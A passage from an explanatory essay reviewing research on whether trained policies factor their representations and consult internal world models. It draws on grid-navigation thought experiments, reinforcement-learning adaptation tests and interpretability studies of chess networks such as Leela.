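Factoring saves no memory if the policy stores the exact value of every variable. With n variables of v values each, there are v^n joint states, and distinguishing them takes n log2 v bits whether or not the representation is factored. Factoring does save memory when a network would otherwise use a separate dimension for each joint state, or when it has to store probabilities rather than exact values.

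A belief about one variable with v possible values takes v − 1 numbers to specify, since the probabilities add up to 1. A joint belief about n such variables can take v^n − 1 numbers, but n separate beliefs take only n(v − 1).

| Variables | Values of each | Numbers for a joint belief | Numbers for separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 3 | about 3.5 billion | 40 |

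Like the saving from factored dynamics, this one depends on independence. Suppose two boxes are either both locked or both open, with equal probability. Separate beliefs give each box a 50% chance of being locked, which implies that the boxes differ half the time. A joint belief can record that they always match, so a policy that finds one box locked needn't try the other.

Whether a compact representation is factored also depends on the policy's goals. If the robot's floor is coloured like a chessboard and the robot only has to report the colour of its square, one bit that flips at every step is enough. Nobody could recover the row or the column from that bit. Factored dynamics in the environment therefore don't guarantee a factored policy. They don't even guarantee that a small good policy exists, as the environment built from an interactive proof shows.

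A network with thousands of spare dimensions does not need to save any, even when the variables are independent and all of them matter. Experiments are needed to find out whether such networks factor their representations anyway.

### Five hidden processes in one stream of symbols

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each symbol combined one sub-symbol from each of five hidden processes. Three of the processes had three possible sub-symbols and the other two had four, which makes 432 possible combinations. The transformers received each combination as a single number, with no indication that it had five parts.

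To predict well, a network has to track what the past symbols indicate about each of the five processes, and this information varies in two dimensions per process. Tracking the processes separately therefore takes 10 dimensions, while tracking them jointly takes 242. Some of the 242 vary very little, so 135 would account for 95% of the variation. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity fell from about 100 before training to 11 after it.

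Five beliefs could share the same ten directions, so a count near ten doesn't establish that each process has its own. Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, held the other four fixed, and recorded which directions of activity changed. The five processes used 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. In all ten pairs of processes, the overlap between one process's two main directions and the other's fell.

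The network in these tests had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint belief. But networks with 480 dimensions had ample room and gave similar results, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

Shai and colleagues prove that beliefs about the processes can be stored separately without losing information if, given each symbol, they can be updated independently. This holds even for a chain in which each process depends on the outputs of the earlier ones, and networks trained on such a chain also learned factored representations. The theorem shows only that a lossless factored representation exists, and the evidence that training finds it is experimental.

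The researchers then broke the theorem's condition by replacing some symbols with random ones. A random symbol is misleading about all five processes. If a symbol looks very unlikely for four of them, it is probably noise, so the network should also give it less weight as evidence about the fifth. Separate beliefs about each process can't represent this connection.

At every noise level, the networks' activity still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed close to that number when there was little noise, but with more noise it gradually expanded as the networks recovered the lost information. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even when it makes their predictions less accurate. However, the same sequence could occur without such a bias if learning the separate beliefs accounted for most of the early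 improvement in predictions and learning the connections between them added less.

Small recurrent networks, an older design, gave the same result as the transformers, but in larger ones the activity no longer dropped off sharply after ten dimensions. Spare capacity may therefore matter more for some designs than for others. All these networks were trained to predict, and a policy that only has to act might not need all five beliefs.

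### When one neuron carries one variable

In these transformers, each process had its own set of directions, but a direction can involve many neurons. In a stricter form of separation, each neuron represents at most one variable. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this arrangement uses the least energy in a simple network, measured by the squares of the network's activity and weights. The network encodes some variables and then reconstructs them exactly, using only weighted sums and added constants, and its neurons' activity can't be negative.

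Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A neuron that encodes one of them needs an added constant of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A neuron that encodes their sum needs a constant of 2 if both variables can be −1 at once. In this simplified case, the more efficient arrangement is the one with the smaller sum of squared constants. That sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate neurons and 4 for the mixed neuron, so separation is more efficient. But if the variables are never very low together, so that their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1.2. Its square is 1.44, which makes mixing more efficient.

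*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) had already proved that representing variables separately uses the least energy when they are independent. Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition for when separation is optimal on any dataset, which depends on the variables' extreme values and pairwise correlations. If every combination of extremes occurs, separation is best even for correlated variables. In one of their datasets, removing a single point made mixing optimal.

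Experiments with more complicated networks followed the same pattern. In one task, the network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. When all combinations of region and position were equally common, separate neurons encoded the two answers. Removing combinations of extreme values made neurons mix the two, while correlations that kept the full range caused less mixing. Without the limits on energy and negative activity, the network didn't use separate neurons for the two answers even when they were independent.

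These proofs therefore derive separate neurons from a penalty on energy use, which is different from a penalty on program length, circuit size or memory size. They give no reason to expect a small policy to separate its variables if its activity is not penalized.

### Goals that vary in parts

Simulated evolution provided early evidence that separate mechanisms depend on having varied goals that share sub-problems. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits of logic gates. Circuits evolved for a fixed goal had no clear modules, but modular circuits evolved when they switched the goal every 20 generations between functions built from the same sub-problems. For example, both goals might require the circuit to check whether two inputs differ and whether another two differ, but one combines the results with "and" and the other with "or".

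When the goal switches, a circuit that solves the two sub-problems separately only has to change how it combines the results, whereas a tangled circuit may need many changes. Varying the goal this way therefore favours circuits that are easy to change, whatever their size. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, add that such goals can greatly speed up evolution compared with a constant goal. But changing goals can't be the only source of modules. Biologists have pointed out that the genes that lay out an insect's body segments form a robust module, although the demands on them don't seem to fluctuate.

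Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied networks that have to handle many combined goals at once. They built each task from a few modules in a larger set. In their main experiments, a module was a set of weights, and the task was to reproduce the output of a small network whose weights were a weighted sum of the chosen modules. They gave an ordinary feedforward network an input and a description of the task, then tested it on combinations it hadn't trained on.

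They described the tasks in several ways. Some of the descriptions, like the second robot's code, kept all the information about the components but scrambled it. The table gives results for tasks that combined up to three of 16 modules. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always giving the average.

| Task description | Linear readout of components from the description | The same from the network's third layer | Performance on new combinations |
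|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of components | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by a reversible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A few worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Even when the description was scrambled, a linear readout could recover the components from the networks' internal activity. Across different ways of describing the tasks, the components were more readable in networks that generalized better. Some networks that received a plain list but failed to generalize had lost this information in their deeper layers, so factored inputs alone aren't enough to preserve it. Redhardt and colleagues reproduced the main findings with policies in a grid world, where each task combined several simpler rewards.

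The theorem about readable components is weaker than these measurements. Suppose a network is right 99% of the time over all tasks, and any two tasks have fewer than 80% of their answers in common. For at least 90% of the tasks, the network must then answer more than 90% of inputs correctly. No other task can match the network's answers that often, because it would have to share more than 80% of its answers with the correct task. The network's answers therefore identify the task and its components. This argument uses only the network's answers, so it applies equally to a lookup table. The success of a linear readout is only an observation, and it doesn't show that separate mechanisms handle the components.

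Another theorem shows that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. The number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of components per task, so memorizing them all would take far more space. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the smaller solution. In the experiments, larger networks generalized better given enough training tasks, even though they had more room to memorize, so their generalization didn't come from a tight limit on size.

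The choice of training tasks mattered more. Suppose modules 1 to 8 are combined only with one another, and likewise modules 9 to 16. Different families of tasks can then produce the same training data but differ on combinations that mix the two groups, so no learner is guaranteed to get those combinations right. In the experiments, performance also fell when some modules appeared very rarely.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) likewise found that image classifiers needed to train on a variety of combinations. With little variety, their accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on combinations they hadn't trained on. The paper also proves that if a network represents each combination as a sum of separate parts, two training combinations for each value are enough. With ten shapes and ten colours, that is about 20 of the 100 combinations.

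*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) claims a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteeing success on new combinations. The network's computation must follow the structure of the task, and each component must carry enough information about the training data but nothing redundant. Of these results, this comes closest to proving that generalization requires separate mechanisms. But it only covers what can be guaranteed from the training data, and a network without that guarantee may still get every new combination right.

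### The same skull from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers rewrote it as a network with ordinary layers. They then took a second network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it in the standard way to reproduce the picture.

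The pictures are nearly identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing weights in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

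The trained network might have a tidy representation that is visible along different directions, just as decoding reveals the second robot's row and column. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining the main directions of variation and by changing weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, while the bred one still varied in meaningful ways.

This is strong evidence that identical outputs don't imply similar internals, but weaker evidence about compact policies. The bred network used only 24 distinct patterns of activity. The trained network used far more within the same layout, so it had plenty of spare capacity. Training failed to reproduce the skull at all in the smaller network that Picbreeder originally produced, before the researchers rewrote it in layers. A compact, well-organized solution existed, but training didn't find it even when the network's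 size was limited.

Kumar and colleagues also distinguish factoring from compression. The shortest description of one picture of a skull needn't include a separate control for the eye or the jaw, because neither moves. Likewise, when the wall layouts were numbered, no bit of a layout's number stood for a particular wall.

Each network had to produce only one picture, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would unify the two sides. The bred network's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them resembled a skull, which suggests the order of learning matters too. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that ordinary training can produce such representations if researchers already know which regularities to reward, but that further training breaks them more easily than it maintains them. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes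 learning that reward automatically, using regular patterns like those in Picbreeder's networks.

Kumar and colleagues also infer from behaviour that a model's internals are fractured. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. These errors show that its behaviour wasn't factored, because the type of object shouldn't affect the sum. GPT-4 got both totals right, but this doesn't show whether it uses the same mechanism to add all objects.

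The results for skulls and for hidden processes are compatible. Shai and colleagues tested whether networks stored different variables separately, using data in which five variables took many combinations of values and nearly every prediction depended on all five. The skulls mainly test whether a network stores a repeated pattern once, which it could do without storing different variables separately, or vice versa.

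### When to expect factoring

The proofs and the experiments support different kinds of factoring, under different conditions.

| Finding | Status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The network's answers identify a task's components | Proved | It gets nearly all tasks right, and the tasks differ clearly |
| Separate beliefs lose no information | Proved | The beliefs can be updated independently after each observation |
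| One variable per neuron uses the least energy | Proved for simple linear networks | Activity can't be negative, and enough extreme combinations occur |
| Training gives different variables separate directions | Observed in small transformers | Synthetic data with independent or nearly independent variables |
| A linear readout recovers the components | Observed in networks that generalize | Training covers the modules and connects them |

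None of these proofs shows that a policy below some size must have separate mechanisms. A limit on program length rules out arbitrary scrambles of many variables, but it allows any encoding that a short rule can translate. The case for factoring is stronger when the variables change separately, the goals depend on all of them, and training includes many of their combinations.

In the grid, a policy trained on one fixed layout is much like the network that drew one skull. The walls never vary, so training doesn't reward the policy for being able to change its information about one wall without affecting the rest. A policy that tours a new layout in every run can store its beliefs about the walls in 19,800 separate numbers, if the walls are independent and each attempted step reveals whether one is there. This loses only the slight dependence between walls created by the rule that every cell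 must be reachable. We expect such a policy to represent the walls separately if it has to use them for many different goals, although no theorem guarantees that training would produce this.

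## How does consulting a model differ from compressing regularities?

A policy could store each wall of the grid separately without using that record to choose its moves. The sixth premise of the compactness argument is that the policy does consult its representation. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes consulting as an exchange in which a planner queries a world model and receives answers. Two programs can make the same moves in every situation even though only one consults a model.

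### Different programs, same moves

In a grid with no walls, a program can always make a correct move without predicting anything, by comparing its row and column with the goal's and reducing either difference.

Another program could compute which cell each of the four moves leads to, measure how far each cell is from the goal, and choose the nearest. It contains a tiny model ("a step east adds one to the column") and queries it four times per decision. Both programs are a few lines long, and if they break ties in the same way, they always make the same moves.

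The grid with walls allows a similar comparison. One program, the route search, stores the walls and searches outward from the goal at every step. The other stores only a table of moves, found by running that search beforehand for every pair of position and goal. To save space, the table is organized by position and then by row of possible goals, and it records only the first move in each row and where the right move changes. Each change takes nine bits, seven for the column and two for the new move, and each row needs about five more bits for its first move and the number of changes. If the move changes three times per row on average, the compressed table takes about 32 million bits instead of 200 million.

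The route search and the compressed table behave identically, so they have the same description length K, and we can recover the walls from either one by asking the same questions.

### Four tests

Four questions separate these programs.

1. Does the policy evaluate states it is not in?
2. Does one change to its stored information about a wall correct every route that depends on that wall?
3. Does more computation improve its decisions?
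4. Does the same stored information serve a new kind of task?

| Test | Comparison rule (open grid) | Route search | Compressed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates other states | No | Yes, every cell the search reaches | No |
| One correction fixes every route | No, it stores nothing about walls | Yes | No, each wall affects many entries |
| More computation helps | No | Yes, until the search reaches the current position | No |
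| Serves new kinds of task | No | Yes, with a different planner | Only some |

Checking whether a program evaluates other states comes closest to the definition of consulting, but a tester has to inspect the program while it runs, and the result can still mislead. To find the move for a goal in column 80, the compressed table's program reads the row from the beginning, through the stored moves for goals in earlier columns. It never works out where a move would lead, but someone who recorded only which cells it was processing might think it was searching.

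A tester can measure the effect of computation from outside by limiting the time for each decision. Suppose the route search can go only 50 steps out from the goal, and uses the comparison rule if it hasn't reached the current position by then. Its moves will always be right when the goal is within 50 steps, but may lead into dead ends when the goal is farther away. With scattered walls, raising the limit to about 200 steps makes every move right, whereas changing the time limit doesn't affect the compressed table's answers.

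But many calculations improve with time without predicting the results of actions. A calculator that finds square roots by Newton's method gets more digits right with each iteration, and it has no actions to compare. The compressed table's program would also do badly if a tester stopped it halfway through a row, and better if it had time to finish reading, though it does no planning.

### When a wall moves

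Since Edward Tolman's experiments on rats, psychologists have changed mazes to test whether animals have internal models of them. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, recreated two of these tasks in a simulated grid. In the detour task, an agent learns the shortest path to a reward, and then a barrier blocks that path. The agent learns about the barrier only at the barrier itself. The task tests whether the agent's choices far from the barrier change immediately.

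Suppose the grid's only wall divides it between columns 50 and 51, with gaps at rows 10 and 90, and the gap at row 10 later closes. Before it closed, east was the only right move from the cell just west of it for 4,450 goals on the other side. Someone can correct the route search by changing one bit, and its next move will be right from any cell. In the compressed table, those 4,450 moves are now wrong, along with many from other cells. Replacing them requires working out the new routes, which is the search the table was built to avoid. Without a correction, both programs would push against the new wall forever, since neither observes walls.

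Machine-learning researchers have turned this idea into a standard experiment. It tests whether an agent can apply new information to states it hasn't visited recently, which *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) calls a key characteristic of model-based learning. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the experiment, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it. The environment has two exits, with rewards of 4 and 2. An agent that enters the area around the better exit can leave only through that exit. Once the agent has learned to go there, the reward at that exit drops from 4 to 1, and the agent trains only inside the surrounding area. An agent that adapts will then head for the other exit from almost everywhere outside that area.

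Wan and colleagues tried three simple learners in a small grid. Each learned to predict states and rewards, and chose actions using these predictions together with a stored value for each state. They performed about equally well before the reward dropped, but only one adapted to the change. At every step, this learner used its model to recalculate the value of a randomly chosen state, so the lower reward gradually affected values throughout the grid.

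Another learner recalculated only the value of the state it was in, so its values outside the training area remained out of date. The third had a model that predicted two steps ahead from the first action alone. Such predictions also depend on the second action, and this learner had formed them while heading for the exit that used to be better. After the change, both of these learners mostly moved back and forth and got no reward. A learner without a model did better because it kept going to the same exit and collecting a reward of 1.

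A policy can use a model and still fail this test. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and MuZero, three deep-learning systems from 2019 and 2020 that learned models of their environments, also adapted poorly. Wan and colleagues believe MuZero failed partly because it updated values only for states it had visited.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy consults a model while it chooses, either. Russek and colleagues describe a method called Dyna, in which a learner stores values and improves them between decisions, using transitions it generates from a model or replays from memory. In the grid, a separate program could keep the wall list and rebuild the compressed table every night. The policy would make mistakes on the day a wall moved and be right the next morning, while only ever reading moves from the table.

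### Habits that look like planning

A policy can even pass a behavioural test without a model anywhere in the system. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed this in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* for the two-step task, a popular experiment for telling planning from habit in people and animals. In their simplified version, the subject chooses action A or B. A leads to state a with probability 0.8 and to state b otherwise, and B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

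Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in b by the rarer route and gets a reward. A simple habit learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because A was followed by a reward. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is the usual way to reach b. Researchers have therefore taken a switch to B as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learned a fixed response to each combination of state and outcome, such as "after a reward in b, choose B". It switched between actions just as a planner would, but without predicting where either action leads, so in the grid's terms it uses a compressed regularity. It also earned more rewards than the simple habit learner, which would give a well-trained animal a reason to adopt this strategy.

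Performance may not distinguish the strategies either. In simulations of the original task, the planner received a reward on 55.7% of trials and the habit learner on 55.8%. In the simplified version, which has less randomness, the figures were 64.9% and 59.4%.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a way to exclude the fixed responses. The experimenters occasionally reversed the transitions, so that A usually led to b and B to a. The best response to a reward in b then depends on which transitions currently hold, so no fixed response is always best. A change in the environment is informative only if it would make the shortcut that a policy might be using fail.

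### A new task for old information

Suppose the grid policy has to reach its goal without entering any cell next to a wall. The route search can keep its wall list and exclude those cells. The compressed table has no entries for such routes, because it stores only one shortest route for each pair.

The table can help with some other new tasks. To find the shorter order in which to visit two goals, a program could trace the stored moves without making them and count the steps. This works because stored moves never run into walls, so each one leads to the next cell in that direction. The program could also check for a wall between two neighbouring cells by looking up the move from one to the other. It would then be using the table as a model. So the same 32 million bits can be stored reactions in one policy and a consulted model in another, depending on what else the policy contains.

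*Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* gives a practical reason to store transitions separately from values. An agent with many goals can then learn a new one by learning new state values and reusing the same transitions. However, the paper acknowledges that a model-free learner could have produced the same results if its input had included the goal.

Success at a new task can mislead too, because a policy may have stored something between a model and a list of moves. Russek and colleagues examine the successor representation, which records how often an agent expects to visit each future state, giving later visits less weight. The value of a state s is then

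V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the weighted number of expected visits to s′ after starting in s, and R(s′) is the reward there.

Suppose an agent walks from A to B to C and stops, and each step of delay multiplies a visit's weight by 0.9. For the starting point A, the agent stores expected visits of 1 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.81 to C. If someone puts a reward of 10 at C, the agent can immediately calculate that A is worth 8.1, although it has never received a reward there. This lets it solve Tolman's latent-learning task, in which an animal explores a maze without rewards and then learns where a reward is. But if a barrier appears between B and C, the stored 0.81 is wrong, and learning about the barrier at B doesn't correct it.

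An experimenter who only moved rewards might conclude that this agent had a full model, and would discover the mistake only by blocking a path. Russek and colleagues also propose versions that can handle more kinds of change by updating the stored visits, either when making a choice or by replaying past experience.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

The tests so far look for a part of the policy that makes predictions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a very different notion of having a model in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that an agent regulates successfully exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates as it acts and observes. The environment itself can always serve as the model behind those beliefs.

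A thermostat shows how the theorem works. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat registers "cold" at 19 degrees or below and "warm" at 20 or above. It turns the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". Its only internal states are "on" and "off".

1. The observer chooses a good set, here all combinations with a temperature from 18 to 21 degrees.
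2. The observer looks for a regulating set R. This is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. One such set is on at 18, on at 19, off at 20 and off at 21.
3. For each internal state x, the observer takes the thermostat to believe that the temperature is one of those paired with x in R. In symbols, ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21.
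4. The observer checks that these beliefs change consistently. If the room is at 18 or 19 and the heater runs for a step, it must then be at 19 or 20. A reading of "warm" leaves only 20, which is compatible with the belief in the "off" state.

Virgo and colleagues let the new belief be less specific than the evidence allows, which they describe as forgetting. In the last step, for example, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 20, but the thermostat "believes" only that it is 20 or 21.

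The proof mainly shows that the system never leaves R if and only if the beliefs taken from R pass this check. If every combination in R leads to another in R, the true temperature is always among those the thermostat "believes" possible. Because R lies within the good set, the thermostat also "believes" at every step that it is meeting its goal. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, including those where the agent observes only part of its environment.

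The theorem makes it easy to attribute a model. The thermostat contains only a switch, and the observer supplies the facts about heating and cooling. The observer could instead have chosen a larger regulating set that also includes "on at 20" and "off at 19". Under that interpretation, the same thermostat believes that the room is between 18 and 20 degrees when the heater is on. Nothing in the thermostat makes either interpretation the correct one. If the thermostat also worked in a very different room, the theorem would let an observer interpret it as having a model of that room instead.

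Virgo and colleagues take the example further with a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so its beliefs never change, yet it satisfies the theorem by holding a door in place. They call such a model trivial and don't think we need to take it seriously. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme. The detective's internal states change with the evidence, so the beliefs the theorem attributes should reflect what the detective knows.

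The theorem can't distinguish the route search from the compressed table because it covers which action follows from each internal state, but not how the agent works out that action. If both programs keep only the latest position and goal, an observer can attribute the same beliefs to them.

Virgo and colleagues say that an agent *can* be interpreted as having the environment as its model, not that it must be. On their view, the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the agent, but the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should start by building a model. They see their result as reconciling the idea of a model with work in artificial life, a field that has produced many agents with no apparent model. Such agents also satisfy the theorem, although their models may be trivial.

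### Is information enough?

Richens and colleagues have a stricter standard than Virgo and colleagues. Someone must be able to recover the environment's actual transition probabilities from the policy, which excludes the doorstop. But they don't require the policy to use that information. On their view, learning a sufficiently competent policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, so the compressed table contains a model of the walls just as the route search does.

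This position has the advantage of not depending on how a programmer or a training process arranged the policy. It also explains why nobody can obtain a broadly competent policy without acquiring the facts about its environment, and it avoids having to draw a line between planning and remembering. A program might store the moves between a few landmarks and search for the rest of the route, and there are many designs between that one and a full table. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise defines a world model broadly and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

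On the opposing view, a policy contains a world model only if some part of it makes predictions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, requires a world model to predict many steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in, and requires those predictions to serve a purpose such as planning or training a policy. *Agentic World Modeling* adds that separating the model from the planner helps to locate errors, since a bad decision could come from wrong predictions or from a poor search. The separation also lets several planners use one model. By this standard, the compressed table doesn't contain a world model, even though it came from one.

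Richens and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection, stating that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the policy uses it for planning. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because its agents were model-based, learning transition probabilities from experience and planning with them. The extraction procedure had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure works from behaviour alone, but not what a learner without an explicit model would contain.

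They also question whether we can show that a policy uses a model by altering its internal representation and checking that its behaviour changes to match. They argue that this risks circular reasoning, because anyone who expects competent behaviour after such changes is already assuming a causal model. The objection matters if the test is meant to prove that a model exists, but it matters less in the grid, where both programs contain the information and the test only shows which one uses a list of walls.

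### What happens after a change

Much of this disagreement is about what to call the compressed table. Both sides can agree that it makes the right moves in the original grid, that an observer can recover the walls from it, and that no policy will adapt to a new wall before information about it arrives. The dispute has practical consequences when someone uses the claim that a policy contains a world model to predict how it will adapt.

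Richens and colleagues come close to this inference. They suggest that learning a set of simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge "(in principle)" to generalize to any task. For the route search, this is true in practice, because the planner can use the wall list for new goals and routes. The compressed table would first need another program to extract the walls and plan with them.

Suppose the gap at row 10 closes and both policies can learn, but only from experience in the cells next to it. If a policy consults a model that records the new wall, its first move from a distant corner should already take the other gap into account. A policy that has only stored moves should keep heading for the closed gap until it has practised new routes, and its errors should disappear near the wall first. Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, not in speed of learning,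 because a model-based agent can choose correctly on the first trial. The prediction holds only if the policy uses its model fully when it chooses, and two of the learners that Wan and colleagues tested did not.

In this situation, recovering the walls could mislead an observer about what the policy can do. Once the compressed table has learned not to step through the closed gap, the usual question about those two neighbouring cells reveals the new wall, and the questions about all other pairs of neighbours still give the right answers. The observer would therefore recover a completely accurate map of the changed grid from a policy that still walks towards the closed gap from far away. The extraction theorem doesn't guarantee this accuracy, because the policy is no longer competent at every goal.

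Consulting an accurate model doesn't guarantee that a policy will adapt to every change either. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a lamp comes on in the same step as a door opens. A planner can't tell from the transition probabilities whether the door controls the lamp or the lamp controls the door. It can act optimally for every goal without knowing which, as long as the wiring stays the same. But if someone disconnects the lamp and forces it to stay on, the planner can't tell from those probabilities whether the door will still open.

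## What has been found inside trained networks of limited size?

In the grid example, anyone who can read the code can tell whether the program searches for a route or uses a compressed table. Training a neural network produces only weights, millions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so researchers have to infer what the network does from its internal activity.

One way to do this is decoding. Researchers record the network's activity in many situations and train a probe, usually a very simple classifier, to predict some fact from it, such as whether there is a wall to the east. If the probe also succeeds in new situations, the activity contains that fact, but the network may not use it. Similarly, an observer can recover the walls from the compressed table, even though the table never uses them.

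To find out what information a network uses, researchers change its internal activity as if a fact were different and check whether its choices change to match. If they do, the activity affects those choices, but this doesn't show that the network uses a model of its world. Overwriting a stored move in the compressed table also changes what the policy does. If altering a network's plan changes its behavior, we still need to know how the network forms its plans.

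### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without searching through future moves. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicts Stockfish's estimate for each legal move, and the policy plays the move with the highest prediction.

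In fast games on Lichess, this policy reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

The network is far too small to be a lookup table of the estimates it was trained on. Each estimate falls into one of 128 bands, so storing them all would take up to 107 billion bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could memorize about 1 billion bits. Chess also has more than 10^40 legal positions, and almost every new game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data.

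Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show how the network arrives at its estimates. It might calculate a few moves ahead or recognize patterns that usually lead to a win. They also compared smaller networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with 16, but no higher with 32. This result fits both explanations, because extra layers leave room for longer calculations and for more elaborate patterns.

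The policy doesn't keep a plan between moves. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves may fall into the top band, and the policy may switch between ways of winning without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a different chess network, the one in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines the network with a search program, but they studied it alone. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter to a decision.

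The study started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for the h4 square should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activity for one square from the changed position into Leela's calculation for the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square averaged only 0.55, excluding the changed square and the square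 where the first move lands.

The network also has connections that carry this information. Its attention weights control how much information passes between squares, and one of them often links the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this one weight, out of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

Other groups of attention weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues blocked only the groups that matched the type of piece making the third move, so that they couldn't carry information away from that move's landing square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A probe identified where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

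The blocked connections are the best evidence that the network uses something like a model. They suggest that it computes what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet, which a stored response to a familiar pattern wouldn't require. However, the network didn't have to learn all the rules involved, because its designers included in the input for each square a list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move.

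These results come from puzzles that are unusually likely to require looking ahead. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before selection, the first two moves land on the same square, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network appears to find the solution partway through its calculation and then drops it. According to its subtitle, learned priors, or preferences for certain moves, override look-ahead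 in such cases. Leela therefore seems to combine some calculation of consequences with these learned preferences.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

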